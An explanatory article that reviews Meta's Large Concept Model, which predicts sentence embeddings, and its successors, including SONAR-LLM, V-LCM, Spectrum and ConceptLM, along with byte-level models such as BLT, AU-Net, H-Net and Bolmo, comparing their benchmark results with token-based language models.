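|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.204 | 0.261 | 69.1% | −0.105 |
| One-Tower | 0.279 | 0.273 | 77.1% | 1.110 |
| Two-Tower | 0.265 | 0.261 | 75.4% | 1.134 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 0.279 | 0.283 | 77.2% | 0.715 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 0.270 | 0.282 | 75.0% | 0.359 |

The negative score means that GPT-2 assigned Base-LCM's sentences a slightly lower probability after the real context than with no context. Base-LCM's mutual information was close to zero or negative on all four sets of texts, while the diffusion models scored between 0.68 and 1.31 and the Quant-LCM models between 0.15 and 0.74. Neither diffusion model was consistently better than the other.

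Mutual information is an imperfect measure of quality because a model can raise it by repeating earlier text. The diffusion models paraphrased a great deal. On C4, their predictions were more than twice as similar to the closest earlier sentence as the true next sentence was. But repetition probably doesn't explain the whole ranking, since Base-LCM stayed closer to earlier sentences than Quant-LCM-d by the same measure, yet had lower mutual information.

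### Which noise levels to train on

The most direct evidence for the averaging account comes from an experiment with Two-Tower alone. A noise schedule determines how often a model encounters each level of noise in training. Barrault and colleagues trained Two-Tower with seven schedules and otherwise the same set-up. Three of them show the pattern on C4:

| Noise schedule | Distance to true vector | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information |
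|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: mostly one fairly high noise level | 0.252 | 70.6% | 0.936 |
| Cosine, the default | 0.265 | 75.4% | 1.134 |
| Wide: noise levels spread evenly | 0.307 | 80.3% | 1.154 |

With the narrow schedule, the model's predictions were closest to the target but worst at distinguishing the true sentence from others, much like Base-LCM's. The wide schedule had the opposite effect. This fits the example of Maya's letter. When the noise is strong, the best prediction is close to an average, and a model trained mostly on strong noise gets little practice at the later steps, where it has to produce one specific sentence. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia text, where contrastive accuracy rose from 71.7% with the narrow schedule to 83.7% with the wide one.

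No schedule was best on every metric. Two quadratic schedules had the highest mutual information on C4, at 1.252 each. The team also tried giving less weight to fragile sentences in training. This raised contrastive accuracy by about one percentage point on C4 and two on Wikipedia, but it lowered mutual information. The team left it out of their later models.

### Writing whole stories

Predicting one sentence after a real context is easier than writing a whole text, where the model has to build on its own earlier sentences. Barrault and colleagues therefore trained the models further on stories from a dataset called Cosmopedia and had them write new ones from prompts. For comparison they trained smaLlama, an ordinary token model with 1.4 billion parameters, on the same data. They scored the stories with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that a story shares with a reference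 story in the same order, and with a coherence model trained to tell natural texts from texts with shuffled sentences:

| Model | ROUGE-L | Coherence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 23.69 | 0.482 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 28.01 | 0.704 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 30.87 | 0.847 |
| One-Tower | 33.40 | 0.968 |
| Two-Tower | 33.64 | 0.938 |
| smaLlama (tokens) | 34.88 | 0.984 |

The token model, smaLlama, beat every concept model on both measures. Its margin over the diffusion models was small, and Barrault and colleagues consider their stories about as coherent as smaLlama's. But smaLlama was also smaller than the concept models, whose 1.6 billion parameters don't include SONAR's frozen encoder and decoder. At this scale, predicting sentences had no advantage in quality, even on stories of several sentences, where planning above the level of words ought to help.

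Barrault and colleagues give several reasons why predicting sentences is harder than predicting tokens. Even with a long context, the next sentence is more uncertain than the next token. Sentences are also separate points in SONAR's space, with gaps between them, but diffusion has worked best on data that vary smoothly, such as images. Finally, a diffusion model doesn't assign each candidate sentence a score, whereas a token model's probabilities allow beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable.

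Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) found the same ranking in *SONAR-LLM*, but with a much wider gap. They used Meta's code to train a squared-error model and a Two-Tower model on simple children's stories, and had GPT-4o grade the results. At the largest size, the token model scored 8.1 for coherence, Two-Tower 2.9 and the squared-error model 1.3. These models were smaller than Meta's and trained on much simpler text, so the size of the gap may not carry over to Meta's models.

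Dragunov and colleagues also trained their own model, SONAR-LLM, which scored 6.0. It predicts one SONAR vector per sentence without diffusion. During training, they pass the predicted vector through the frozen SONAR decoder and apply the ordinary next-token loss to the words of the true sentence. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) rejects squared error because it leads to averaging, and uses a similar loss. With this loss, the vector doesn't have to match any one sentence. After Maya opens her letter, it only has to make the decoder give both "burst" and "laughed" a fair probability after "She". The decoder then chooses between the words, as an ordinary language model does.

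## How well did the Large Concept Model perform, and what was built on it?

In the small-scale comparison, an ordinary token model performed slightly better than every concept model. Barrault and colleagues then enlarged Two-Tower to seven billion parameters and compared it with open token models of about the same size. Its news summaries shared at least as many words with human-written ones as the token models' summaries did, but they were less fluent and left out more of the main points. Later projects mostly kept feeding sentence vectors to a model but went back to training it on words.

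The larger model has one more denoiser layer than the small one, its internal vectors are twice as wide, and it can take in 2,048 sentences of context, up from 128. The team trained it on 2.3 billion documents containing 2.7 trillion tokens, or 142.4 billion sentences. They then fine-tuned it on 389 million sentences from public collections of instructions with answers, training it to predict only the 53 million sentences in the answers.

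### Summaries of news articles

Barrault and colleagues compared the model with instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Google's Gemma-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on summarizing news articles. The articles came from CNN DailyMail, where a typical summary has four sentences, and XSum, where it has one.

ROUGE-L here compares each summary with the human-written one. Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that a sentence is acceptable English (fluency), that everything in the summary comes from the article (attribution), and that the summary captures the article's main ideas (coverage).

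| Summaries by | CNN DailyMail: ROUGE-L | Fluency | Coverage | XSum: ROUGE-L | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 0.850 | 0.586 | – | 0.987 | 0.418 |
| Gemma-7B | 31.14 | 0.963 | 0.560 | 18.20 | 0.769 | 0.446 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.06 | 0.972 | 0.676 | 21.22 | 0.922 | 0.621 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.97 | 0.973 | 0.692 | 20.35 | 0.941 | 0.658 |
| Two-Tower | 36.47 | 0.767 | 0.459 | 23.71 | 0.683 | 0.284 |

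Two-Tower had the best ROUGE-L of these models on both datasets, and it copied phrases from the articles about as often as the human writers did. But it had the lowest fluency and coverage scores on both. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may favor text written by language models, since the human summaries often score lower too. That could explain the fluency scores on CNN DailyMail, but on XSum the human summaries had the highest fluency scores. Two-Tower's coverage was also well below that of the human summaries on both datasets, so such a bias can't explain the whole gap.

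### Long documents

Barrault and colleagues also tested the models on documents of about 5,000 words, asking for summaries of 5%, 10% or 20% of the original length. These are the results for 5%:

| Model | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Attribution | Coverage | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 25.21 | 0.688 | 0.357 | 0.174 | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.36 | 0.854 | 0.656 | 0.296 | 51.2% |
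| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.67 | 0.931 | 0.488 | 0.314 | 7.6% |
| Two-Tower | 26.88 | 0.796 | 0.628 | 0.196 | 6.0% |

The Large Concept Model's summaries were fairly faithful to the source document but missed many of its main ideas. In the results table, they score high on attribution (SH-4) and low on coverage (SH-5). Coverage didn't improve when the model could write longer summaries, and was 0.187 at the 20% setting. Barrault and colleagues conclude that the summaries can be attributed to the source, but their text mistakenly cites SH-5 as the high score instead of SH-4.

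Barrault and colleagues suggest that Llama may have a large lead in ROUGE-L because it saw the test data in training, or because Gemma and Mistral struggle with long inputs. They also note that their own model had trained on few long documents.

In summary expansion, the model writes a long article from a short summary. ROUGE-L is less informative here because many different articles would be acceptable. On CNN DailyMail, Two-Tower scored 0.474 for fluency, while the other three models scored between 0.844 and 0.959, and its output was the most repetitive. On XSum, its fluency was 0.603, ahead of Gemma but well behind Mistral and Llama. These results also count against the idea that predicting sentences helps with long texts.

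### Forty-two languages

The Large Concept Model was trained only on English, but Barrault and colleagues had it summarize news articles in 42 languages from a collection called XLSum, without any further training. In English it scored 23.5 ROUGE-L, compared with 20.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Across the six XLSum languages that both models officially support, it averaged 20.2, compared with 19.7 for Llama.

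English is one of those six languages and accounts for nearly all of the difference. On the other five (French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai), the models are tied, both averaging about 19.5. Barrault and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their model beats Llama on the average over foreign languages.

A tie is still a good result for a model that had never trained on those languages. The model also scored above 20 in Burmese, Hausa, Welsh and Southern Pashto, which have far less text available. Its highest reported score was 30.4, in Vietnamese. However, scores in different languages aren't directly comparable, because ROUGE-L depends on how a program divides each language into words.

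The model could summarize articles in other languages because the frozen SONAR encoder and decoder had already learned those languages. The encoder turned a Burmese article into vectors much like those in the model's training data. The test shows that SONAR's alignment is good enough for a summarizer trained in one language to work in another, but not that predicting sentences helps a model learn languages. An English token model with a translation system at each end would have been a more informative comparison than Llama, since it would also get its other languages from translation data.

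### Adding a plan

Barrault and colleagues also tried to make the model plan above the level of sentences. They divided their training texts into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences and had Llama-3.1-8B write a short description of each paragraph's topic. They then trained a One-Tower model to predict sentence embeddings and two other kinds of vector. One marks the end of a paragraph, and the other is the embedding of a topic description, which serves as a plan for the next paragraph.

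The planning model's stories scored 2.82 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.74 for a model of the same size trained on the same texts without plans. The difference is statistically significant but tiny compared with the standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 within each group. Llama-3.1-8B also graded the stories, so it may have favored those that followed its own style of outline. The experiment didn't test the researchers' original idea of a separate planning model whose plans could cover several vectors.

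### The cost of generating text

The number of attention comparisons in a transformer grows with the square of the input's length. The Large Concept Model turns each sentence into one vector, so a text of 20,000 tokens in 20-token sentences becomes 1,000 vectors, and each layer makes 1/400 as many comparisons. But the model also has to encode the input, run 40 denoising steps for every new sentence and decode the result.

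Barrault and colleagues counted all of these operations for their 1.6-billion- and seven-billion-parameter models. The concept model needs more computation when sentences are shorter, so 200 tokens take more as ten sentences of 20 tokens than as five of 40. By their count, an ordinary model needs less computation than the concept model only when sentences average about ten tokens or fewer, and the concept model's advantage grows with the length of the text.

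These counts are theoretical, and a model that needs fewer operations isn't necessarily faster. AIRI, the institute whose researchers developed SONAR-LLM, says the diffusion version has no speed advantage. One likely reason is that the denoising steps have to run one after another. For a 27-token sentence, the large model runs 5 + 40 × 14 = 565 layers in succession to produce the vector. SONAR's decoder then runs its 24 layers 27 times to produce the words, which adds 648 and brings the total to 1,213. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, needs 27 × 32 = 864. The concept model can recover some of this time by decoding several finished sentences at once.

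### What the tests left out

The published tests covered continuing and summarizing texts, writing stories, and expanding summaries. Barrault and colleagues reported no results on standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics or programming, so there is little evidence about the model's knowledge or reasoning ability.

Next-token training rewards a model for raising the probability of the right token at the expense of the others. Meta's researchers consider this critical for multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics, where one wrong symbol can ruin an answer. Their diffusion models have no equivalent, so they had reason to expect difficulties with such tasks.

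Long sentences were another problem. A sentence of more than 120 characters may express several ideas, and splitting it doesn't necessarily separate them. Barrault and colleagues proposed looking for better ways to split text, or representing one sentence with several vectors. They presented the model as a proof of feasibility and expected that matching the leading models of the time would require better data, a better architecture and more than 70 billion parameters.

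### What later models kept

The main successors differ in how much of the original design they retain:

| Model | Input | Output | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | Sentence vectors | Sentence vectors | Diffusion |
| V-LCM | Sentence, image and video vectors | Sentence vectors | Diffusion |
| SONAR-LLM | Sentence vectors | Sentence vectors | Next-token loss, through SONAR's decoder |
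| Spectrum | Sentence vectors and a written prompt | Tokens | Next-token loss |
| ConceptLM | Tokens | Tokens, guided by predicted codes | Next-token loss and squared error |

Later work has used sentence vectors more often to feed text into a model than as outputs for the model to predict. Only V-LCM still uses diffusion.

### V-LCM: images and video in the same space

In *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026) extended SONAR to images and video. Their encoder, V-SONAR, adds a small network to an existing vision model and learns to give each image or video the same vector as its caption. They trained it to minimize the squared error between the two vectors, using 12 million captioned images, two million videos with machine-written captions and 200,000 videos with human-checked captions. They kept SONAR's text encoder frozen, as FAIR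 had when it added speech.

The Large Concept Model could then caption videos without any training on images or video. On three sets of clips, it scored 1.15 to 4.76 BLEU points below the strongest vision-language model in the comparison. It could also summarize longer videos from a series of clip vectors. When Qiu and colleagues decoded each vector into a caption and gave the model the re-encoded caption instead, the summaries got worse, especially for long videos. They conclude that the model uses visual information that the captions lack, although decoding errors could also have contributed.

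V-LCM is the same concept model after fine-tuning on M3IT, a collection of image and video tasks in many languages. It had the best scores on all three sets of questions about videos, including 63.9 ROUGE-L on IVQA, where the next-best model scored 54.2. On questions about pictures of documents, it scored only 34.1, compared with 57.4 for the best model, perhaps because a single vector is too small to hold a page of print. In a test across 62 languages, V-LCM beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Meta's PLM-8B in every language but Dutch, though training on M3IT's own training data may have given it an advantage.

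This project also showed a disadvantage of building on a frozen space. Qiu and colleagues got clearly better captions with SONAR's successor, OmniSONAR, but V-LCM had to use the original SONAR because the Large Concept Model was trained on it.

### SONAR-LLM: vectors trained on words

Dragunov and colleagues found that SONAR-LLM's word-based loss recovers much of the quality lost with squared error and diffusion. They tested their largest story models on writing the third sentence of a story from the first two. SONAR-LLM and the token model both scored 39.4 ROUGE-L, compared with 31.2 for Two-Tower, the diffusion model, and 26.1 for the squared-error model.

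Dragunov and colleagues tested the harder task of summarization with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on a data mixture that included news articles. On XSum, SONAR-LLM scored 18.5 ROUGE-L, against 20.2 for the token model and 12.0 for Two-Tower. On CNN DailyMail, the scores were 15.5, 18.4 and 10.1, respectively. Meta's much larger Two-Tower had scored 23.71 on XSum, so these results are better evidence about the training objectives than about how good a concept model can become.

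Dragunov and colleagues also tried training SONAR's decoder along with the rest of the model. The summaries didn't improve significantly, but accuracy rose from 21.6% to 41% on a test that requires finding an exact number in a long text. This fits the evidence that numbers are fragile in SONAR's space, and suggests that a frozen decoder is acceptable for ordinary prose but reduces accuracy when exact numbers matter.

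Dropping diffusion also makes generation simpler, since the model predicts each vector in a single pass. In theory, SONAR-LLM needs less compute than a token model of the same design once a text reaches about 4,096 tokens. That estimate assumes sentences of 60 tokens, more than twice the average in Meta's training data. Shorter sentences mean more vectors for the same amount of text, so the text would have to be longer before SONAR-LLM had the advantage.

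### Spectrum: sentences in, tokens out

Spectrum, FAIR's own successor to the Large Concept Model, generates text with a token model, Llama 3.2 3B, instead of predicting sentence vectors. It turns a document into OmniSONAR vectors and processes them with a six-layer encoder. Llama then reads the question and writes the answer, drawing on the encoder's output through added cross-attention layers.

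Janeiro and colleagues trained Spectrum only on English, in several stages. They first trained the encoder to predict the next sentence's vector. For this stage, a contrastive objective like the one used to train OmniSONAR led to better later results than squared error. They then trained the encoder and the cross-attention layers to help a frozen Llama predict the words of the next sentence, and later the rest of the document. They updated Llama's parameters only in the final fine-tuning.

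In a preliminary experiment, Janeiro and colleagues trained a version of Spectrum to reproduce documents from their sentence vectors. It scored 99.71 BLEU on documents averaging 6,725 characters. Sentence vectors can therefore preserve nearly all the text of ordinary prose, provided the decoder is trained to reconstruct text from them.

They next tested Spectrum on documents in many languages, with the prompts and answers in English:

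| Model | XBelebele (reading comprehension) | SIB200 (topics) | Taxi1500 (Bible verses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.03% | 65.69% | 19.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.06% | 66.07% | 24.18% |
| Spectrum | 61.85% | 79.95% | 36.9% |

XBelebele is the fairest of the three tests, because Spectrum's fine-tuning included the English training sets of the other two. Spectrum scored almost nine points higher than Llama 3B on XBelebele, which is a substantial gain. But it adds 6.5 billion parameters to Llama's three billion, not counting OmniSONAR, and it still scored slightly below Llama 8B. Its advantage over Llama 3B is mainly in languages other than English. On a test that involves choosing the right ending for a passage, it did somewhat worse than Llama 3B in English but nearly ten points better in languages with little training data.

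Spectrum also accepts speech, with little loss in accuracy. On a version of the reading test with recordings, it scored 62.74%, compared with 63.64% for the same passages as text. Janeiro and colleagues calculate that, for long documents with moderately long answers, it needs between a sixth and a half as many operations as comparable token models. It encodes a document only once and can reuse the result for further questions. However, it lacks the original model's ability to produce output that a decoder can render in any language.

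*SentenceSSM* (Lyu, 2026) also uses sentence vectors only as input. It feeds SONAR embeddings to Mamba2, a design that keeps a running memory of the text instead of using attention, and trains a decoder jointly with Mamba2. Lyu reasons that Mamba2 must select what to keep in memory at each step, and a whole sentence provides more information for that selection than a fragment of one.

### ConceptLM: concepts alongside tokens

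In ConceptLM, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, each "concept" represents a group of four tokens instead of a sentence encoded with SONAR. The model averages the four tokens' hidden states, cuts the average into segments and matches each segment to an entry in that segment's own small codebook. It learns to predict the next group's concept as a weighted mixture of codebook entries, and adds the prediction to the hidden states it uses to predict tokens.

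The concept prediction uses squared error, which did badly in Base-LCM. Squared error can lead the model to predict a blurred average of several plausible concepts, but this does less harm here because the model still chooses each word from token probabilities and the concept only guides the choice.

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* reports consistent but modest gains. A 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model with concept prediction averaged 45.1% accuracy on nine tasks, compared with 43.9% for the original design and 43.5% for a version with two extra token layers. ContextLM, a similar model without an explicit concept vocabulary, reached 45.0%, so the vocabulary added very little. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.6% on four benchmarks after further training with concept prediction, and 47.5% after further training without it.

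ConceptLM starts a new group every four tokens, even in the middle of a phrase. DLCM, another model from 2026, can vary the size of its groups with the text.

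## Can a model read raw bytes and choose its own units?

ConceptLM builds its units out of tokens, so it still depends on a tokenizer. FAIR's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) groups raw bytes into patches without one. At eight billion parameters, it did about as well as a comparable Llama 3 model, and far better on questions about spelling. But Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues noted in *Bolmo* (2025) that a year after BLT's release, every leading language model still used tokens.

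### What a tokenizer fixes in advance

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Before training, a program finds the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size (128,000 entries for Llama 3). The sample determines which strings get their own token, and the model can't change that later.

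A token's embedding doesn't indicate how the token is spelled. In *From Bytes to Ideas*, Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2025) give the example of "strawberry" and "strawberries", which share nine letters, a fact the model has to learn. A typing error can turn a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. Text in languages that are rare in the sample is split into many short pieces, so the same content takes more steps. Prompts that stop in the middle of a word also cause problems, because the tokenizer would have split the finished word differently.

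Enlarging the vocabulary makes tokens longer, but the gain is small relative to the added size. Meta quadrupled the size of the embedding table between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the average token grew only from 3.7 to 4.4 bytes.

### Why plain byte models are expensive

An ordinary transformer can read bytes instead of tokens, with a vocabulary of 256 values, but the text then takes up more than four times as many positions. More efficient attention doesn't help much, because most of a large model's computation happens in the feed-forward networks, which run at every position.

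Videau and colleagues trained a byte model and a token model on the same text. The byte model needed nearly six times as much computation and processed text less than a quarter as fast. It scored 63.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, while the token model scored 63.6%.

Much of the extra computation goes into easy predictions, such as the last letters of a long word. An earlier model, MegaByte, saved computation by grouping bytes into fixed-size blocks, but these can split the same word differently each time it occurs, and a run of spaces gets as much computation as a formula. BLT puts its boundaries where the next byte is hard to predict.

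### Where a new patch starts

Pagnoni and colleagues first train a separate byte model with 100 million parameters. At each position it gives every possible next byte v a probability p(v), and a program computes the entropy of those probabilities. *KazByte* (2026), which uses the same method to adapt Qwen models to Kazakh, writes the formula with the minus sign that the original paper leaves out:

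H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 bits if the model is certain and 3 bits if it considers eight bytes equally likely. If it gives one byte a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. BLT starts a new patch at any byte whose entropy, computed before the byte is known, exceeds a threshold. These are invented values for the phrase "in the zoo":

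| Byte | i | n | space | t | h | e | space | z | o | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 2 bits, the patches are "in ", "the ", "z" and "oo". With a threshold of 3 bits, they are "in the " and "zoo". Developers choose the threshold that gives the average patch length they want.

Pagnoni and colleagues also tried starting a new patch when the entropy rises by more than a threshold from one byte to the next. With a threshold of 1 bit, the phrase splits into "in ", "the " and "zoo". The first "o" no longer starts a patch because its entropy, though high, is lower than that of the "z" before it.

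Both rules use only earlier bytes because later ones don't exist yet during generation. Byte-pair encoding can depend on later bytes, so a tokenizer may cut "Hello Wor!" after "Wor" but keep "World" whole in "Hello World!".

### From bytes to patches and back

A single byte carries little information, so BLT adds information about the bytes just before it. At the last "o" of "in the zoo", it takes the groups of three to eight bytes that end there, from "zoo" to " the zoo". There are far too many possible groups to give each its own vector, so a hash function (a fixed arithmetic formula) turns each group into a row number in a table of 500,000 vectors. Some groups share a row. BLT adds the six resulting vectors to the byte's own embedding.

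In tests with a one-billion-parameter model, these additions substantially reduced the loss on Wikipedia, from 0.892 to 0.831 bits per byte. This measure divides the prediction loss by the number of bytes in the text, so byte and token models can be compared fairly.

A small local encoder, with one layer in the largest BLT, then processes the bytes. Each patch gets a vector that starts as a summary of its bytes and gains more detail from them through cross-attention. The latent transformer, which has 32 layers and 6.4 billion parameters, processes these patch vectors much as an ordinary model processes token embeddings.

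Finally, a six-layer local decoder predicts the next byte by cross-attending to the latent transformer's output. The program appends the byte and checks the entropy of the following one. If the entropy is below the threshold, the decoder continues from the same patch output. Otherwise, a new patch begins and the latent transformer runs again.

BLT's patch vectors change how it processes text, but it still writes out every byte. If a BLT model reasons step by step, it has to write out the steps, and people can read them as easily as a token model's.

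### The comparison with Llama 3

Pagnoni and colleagues trained pairs of models with one to eight billion parameters. Each pair used the same data and a main transformer of the same size, and BLT matched or beat the token model throughout. They then trained eight-billion-parameter models for longer, with equal computation. The token model, which had Llama 3's design and tokenizer, saw one trillion tokens, or more than four trillion bytes. They also trained a BLT that starts its patches after spaces:

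| Test | Llama 3 design | BLT, entropy patches | BLT, space patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 77.6 | 79.6 | 75.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 53.3 | 52.1 | 49.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 58.1 | 57.4 | 54.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.2 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.1 | 35.4 | 27.4 |
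| Average | 60.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| Bytes per unit in training | 4.4 | 4.5 | 6.1 |

A lead of about one point is best read as a tie. The entropy version also had an advantage in the tests, because the team lowered its threshold from 0.6 to 0.1. This shortened the patches and improved the scores but required more runs of the latent transformer, so the models had equal computation only in training.

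### Do longer patches help?

BLT needs less computation to run when its patches are longer. With patches of eight bytes, the latent transformer runs a little over half as often as a Llama 3 model, and Pagnoni and colleagues report a saving of nearly 50%. Developers can use the saved computation to run a larger model. A BLT with 6.6 billion parameters and eight-byte patches uses the same computation per byte as a token model with 3.9 billion parameters. The token model was better at first, but BLT overtook it after about a trillion bytes of training, 2.5 times the amount that is optimal for a token model of that size.

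FAIR's later work makes the case for long patches look weaker. For *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 BLT models of up to about seven billion parameters and found that the best patch length for English was slightly under four bytes. The best length fell from 3.7 to 3.3 bytes as training compute grew twentyfold, whereas Pagnoni and colleagues had earlier suggested that larger models might favor longer patches. In one comparison of models that took equal compute to run, a 3.3-billion-parameter model with four-byte patches scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model with eight-byte patches scored 68.6%.

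The two results may be compatible. By Limisiewicz and colleagues' formula for training cost, both of those models were trained on roughly 400 billion bytes, while the long-patch BLT began to perform better only at a trillion. Those two models also lacked the hashed embeddings. Long patches may help only models that are trained far past the optimal point, as many commercial ones are.

The best length also depends on the language. With the same training budget, it was 3.7 bytes for English and 8.1 for Hindi, which needs about 2.6 times as many bytes for the same content. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 tokenizers make tokens too long for English and too short for Hindi and Vietnamese. A BLT developer can correct this by changing the threshold.

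### Spelling, noise and rare languages

BLT's clearest advantage is on tasks that depend on individual characters. Pagnoni and colleagues corrupted HellaSwag in five ways, such as dropping 10% of the characters or randomizing capital letters. BLT averaged 64.3%, compared with 56.9% for the token model trained on the same data. Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much text, also scored 64.3%.

On CUTE, a set of spelling and word-editing tasks, BLT scored 54.1% and the token model 27.5%. BLT spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the token model. But it was worse at deleting a word from a sentence (56.1% against 75.5%). It swapped two letters correctly only 11.5% of the time.

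The size of the gap on CUTE probably depends on the set-up. Pagnoni and colleagues concede that better prompts might have helped the token models, and a score of 1.1% on spelling suggests that the model misunderstood the task. In *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a token model with only 200 million parameters scored 70% on CUTE, while a byte model of the same size scored 99%.

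BLT was also better at translating rare languages into English. Its BLEU score rose from 4.7 to 12.7 for Bengali and from 1.7 to 7.4 for Georgian, though a score of 7.4 still means a poor translation. Over 27 languages, the average rose from 12.1 to 14.0. Translation out of English improved by only half a point on average and got worse for Vietnamese and Thai.

### Costs and slow generation

Pagnoni and colleagues measured efficiency by counting operations. They warn that BLT may be slower in practice than these counts imply, because existing software is built for token models. They tested most of their design choices on models of one billion parameters or fewer and took the ratio of data to model size from Llama 3.

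The entropy model also causes a problem with repetitive text. In one multiple-choice question, a phrase about a deviation appeared in all four answers. The phrase was hard to predict the first time and easy after that, so BLT grouped the later copies into very long patches and gave them little computation, even though the question depends on the differences between the answers. For the large model, the team cleared the entropy model's memory at each new line and used the rule based on rises in entropy.

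Generation is also slow because the decoder runs once for every byte. When a model serves few users at a time, the chip spends most of its time loading the model's parameters from memory, and BLT's decoder has to load its share several times to write one word. Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, proposed three remedies and tested them with models of one and three billion parameters:

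- BLT-D appends a block of 4, 8 or 16 blank bytes and fills in several at once, starting with those it is surest of. This is a form of diffusion in which blanks take the place of random noise. It reduces memory traffic by more than half, and by up to 92% with 16-byte blocks, but the longest blocks make its program code worse.
- BLT-S needs no retraining. The local decoder keeps writing past the end of the patch, and the full model then checks the draft in one pass and keeps everything up to the first mistake. This saves up to 77% with no loss in task performance.
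- BLT-DV drafts as BLT-D does and checks as BLT-S does, for savings of up to 81%.

BLT-D's training also lowers its scores on standard benchmarks. The three-billion-parameter version with 16-byte blocks scored 66.9% on ARC-Easy, compared with 74.3% for plain BLT. All of the savings are estimates based on how often each component runs, and Kallini and colleagues leave timing the models in optimized software to future work.

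### Splitting at words, or learning where to split

In June 2025, Videau and colleagues at FAIR presented AU-Net, which splits text at spaces instead of using an entropy model. It can stack levels for single words, pairs of words and groups of four. To move up a level, the model keeps only the last vector in each group, because attention has already gathered the earlier context there. On the way back down, it uses each group's vector to help predict the next group. The top level of a four-stage AU-Net must therefore help predict the next four words, a shorter span than the whole sentences the Large Concept Model predicts.

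At eight billion parameters, an AU-Net with a single level above the bytes scored 51.1% on MMLU, compared with 49.6% for a token model trained on the same data. Among the smaller models, the four-stage version scored highest on HellaSwag, at 73.7% against the token model's 70.2%, but it had more than twice as many parameters and used about a quarter more computation. When Videau and colleagues held computation equal across a range of sizes, AU-Net did about as well as the token model on several tests but worse on MMLU and school mathematics. The simplest AU-Net was slightly faster than the token model in measured training speed. AU-Net's reliance on spaces hurts it in Chinese, where it scored 28.0% on MMLU and the token model scored 33.0%.

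H-Net learns its boundaries along with everything else. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, reasoned that a new unit tends to begin where the context changes. Their model compares each byte's vector with the previous one and computes a boundary score:

p = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity)

A new chunk starts when the score p is at least 0.5. For example, a similarity of 0.8 gives a p of 0.1, which doesn't start a new chunk, and a similarity of −0.4 gives a p of 0.7, which does.

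Boundaries are hard to train because each one is either there or not. A tiny change to the parameters usually leaves them all where they were, so there is no signal showing which direction is better. H-Net gets around this by blending each chunk's output with the one before it. If the boundary probability p is 0.6, the result is 60% the new chunk and 40% the old, so even a slight change in p affects the prediction. A further penalty keeps the average chunk length near a target.

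Hwang and colleagues compared H-Net with a token model of 1.3 billion parameters, using equal data and computation. The token model averaged 55.5% on seven tests. H-Net averaged 56.2% with one level of chunks and 58.2% with two. A version that split text at spaces scored 57.1%, so learning the boundaries brought no benefit in English until the team added a second level. The one-level model had mostly learned to split at spaces.

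Learned boundaries are more useful in data without spaces. On a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, the two-level H-Net scored 66.3%, the version that splits at spaces 62.9% and the token model 59.9%. On human DNA, models without chunks needed about 3.6 times as much data as H-Net to reach the same accuracy. Hwang and colleagues didn't compare H-Net with BLT because they considered BLT too complex to set up, so their experiments don't show whether learned boundaries are better than entropy-based ones.

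### Converting token models, and doing without patches

Minixhofer and colleagues think byte models have stayed out of use because researchers keep training them from scratch, while developers of token models keep improving their data and methods. Their model, Bolmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from a finished token model, Olmo 3 7B. They kept Olmo's main transformer, added small byte-level components, and trained the new model to imitate Olmo before training it further on text. This took 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical training budget. Bolmo beat a seven-billion-parameter BLT by 16.5 percentage points on science and technology questions.

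Pagnoni and colleagues had tried something similar by starting BLT from Llama 3.1. That version scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 25.2% for a BLT trained from scratch on the same amount of new text, but it scored below Llama 3.1 on all seven tests. Bolmo has come closer to its source model's performance and surpasses it on spelling and, on average, on programming. None of these later byte models is larger than the largest BLT, which has eight billion parameters.

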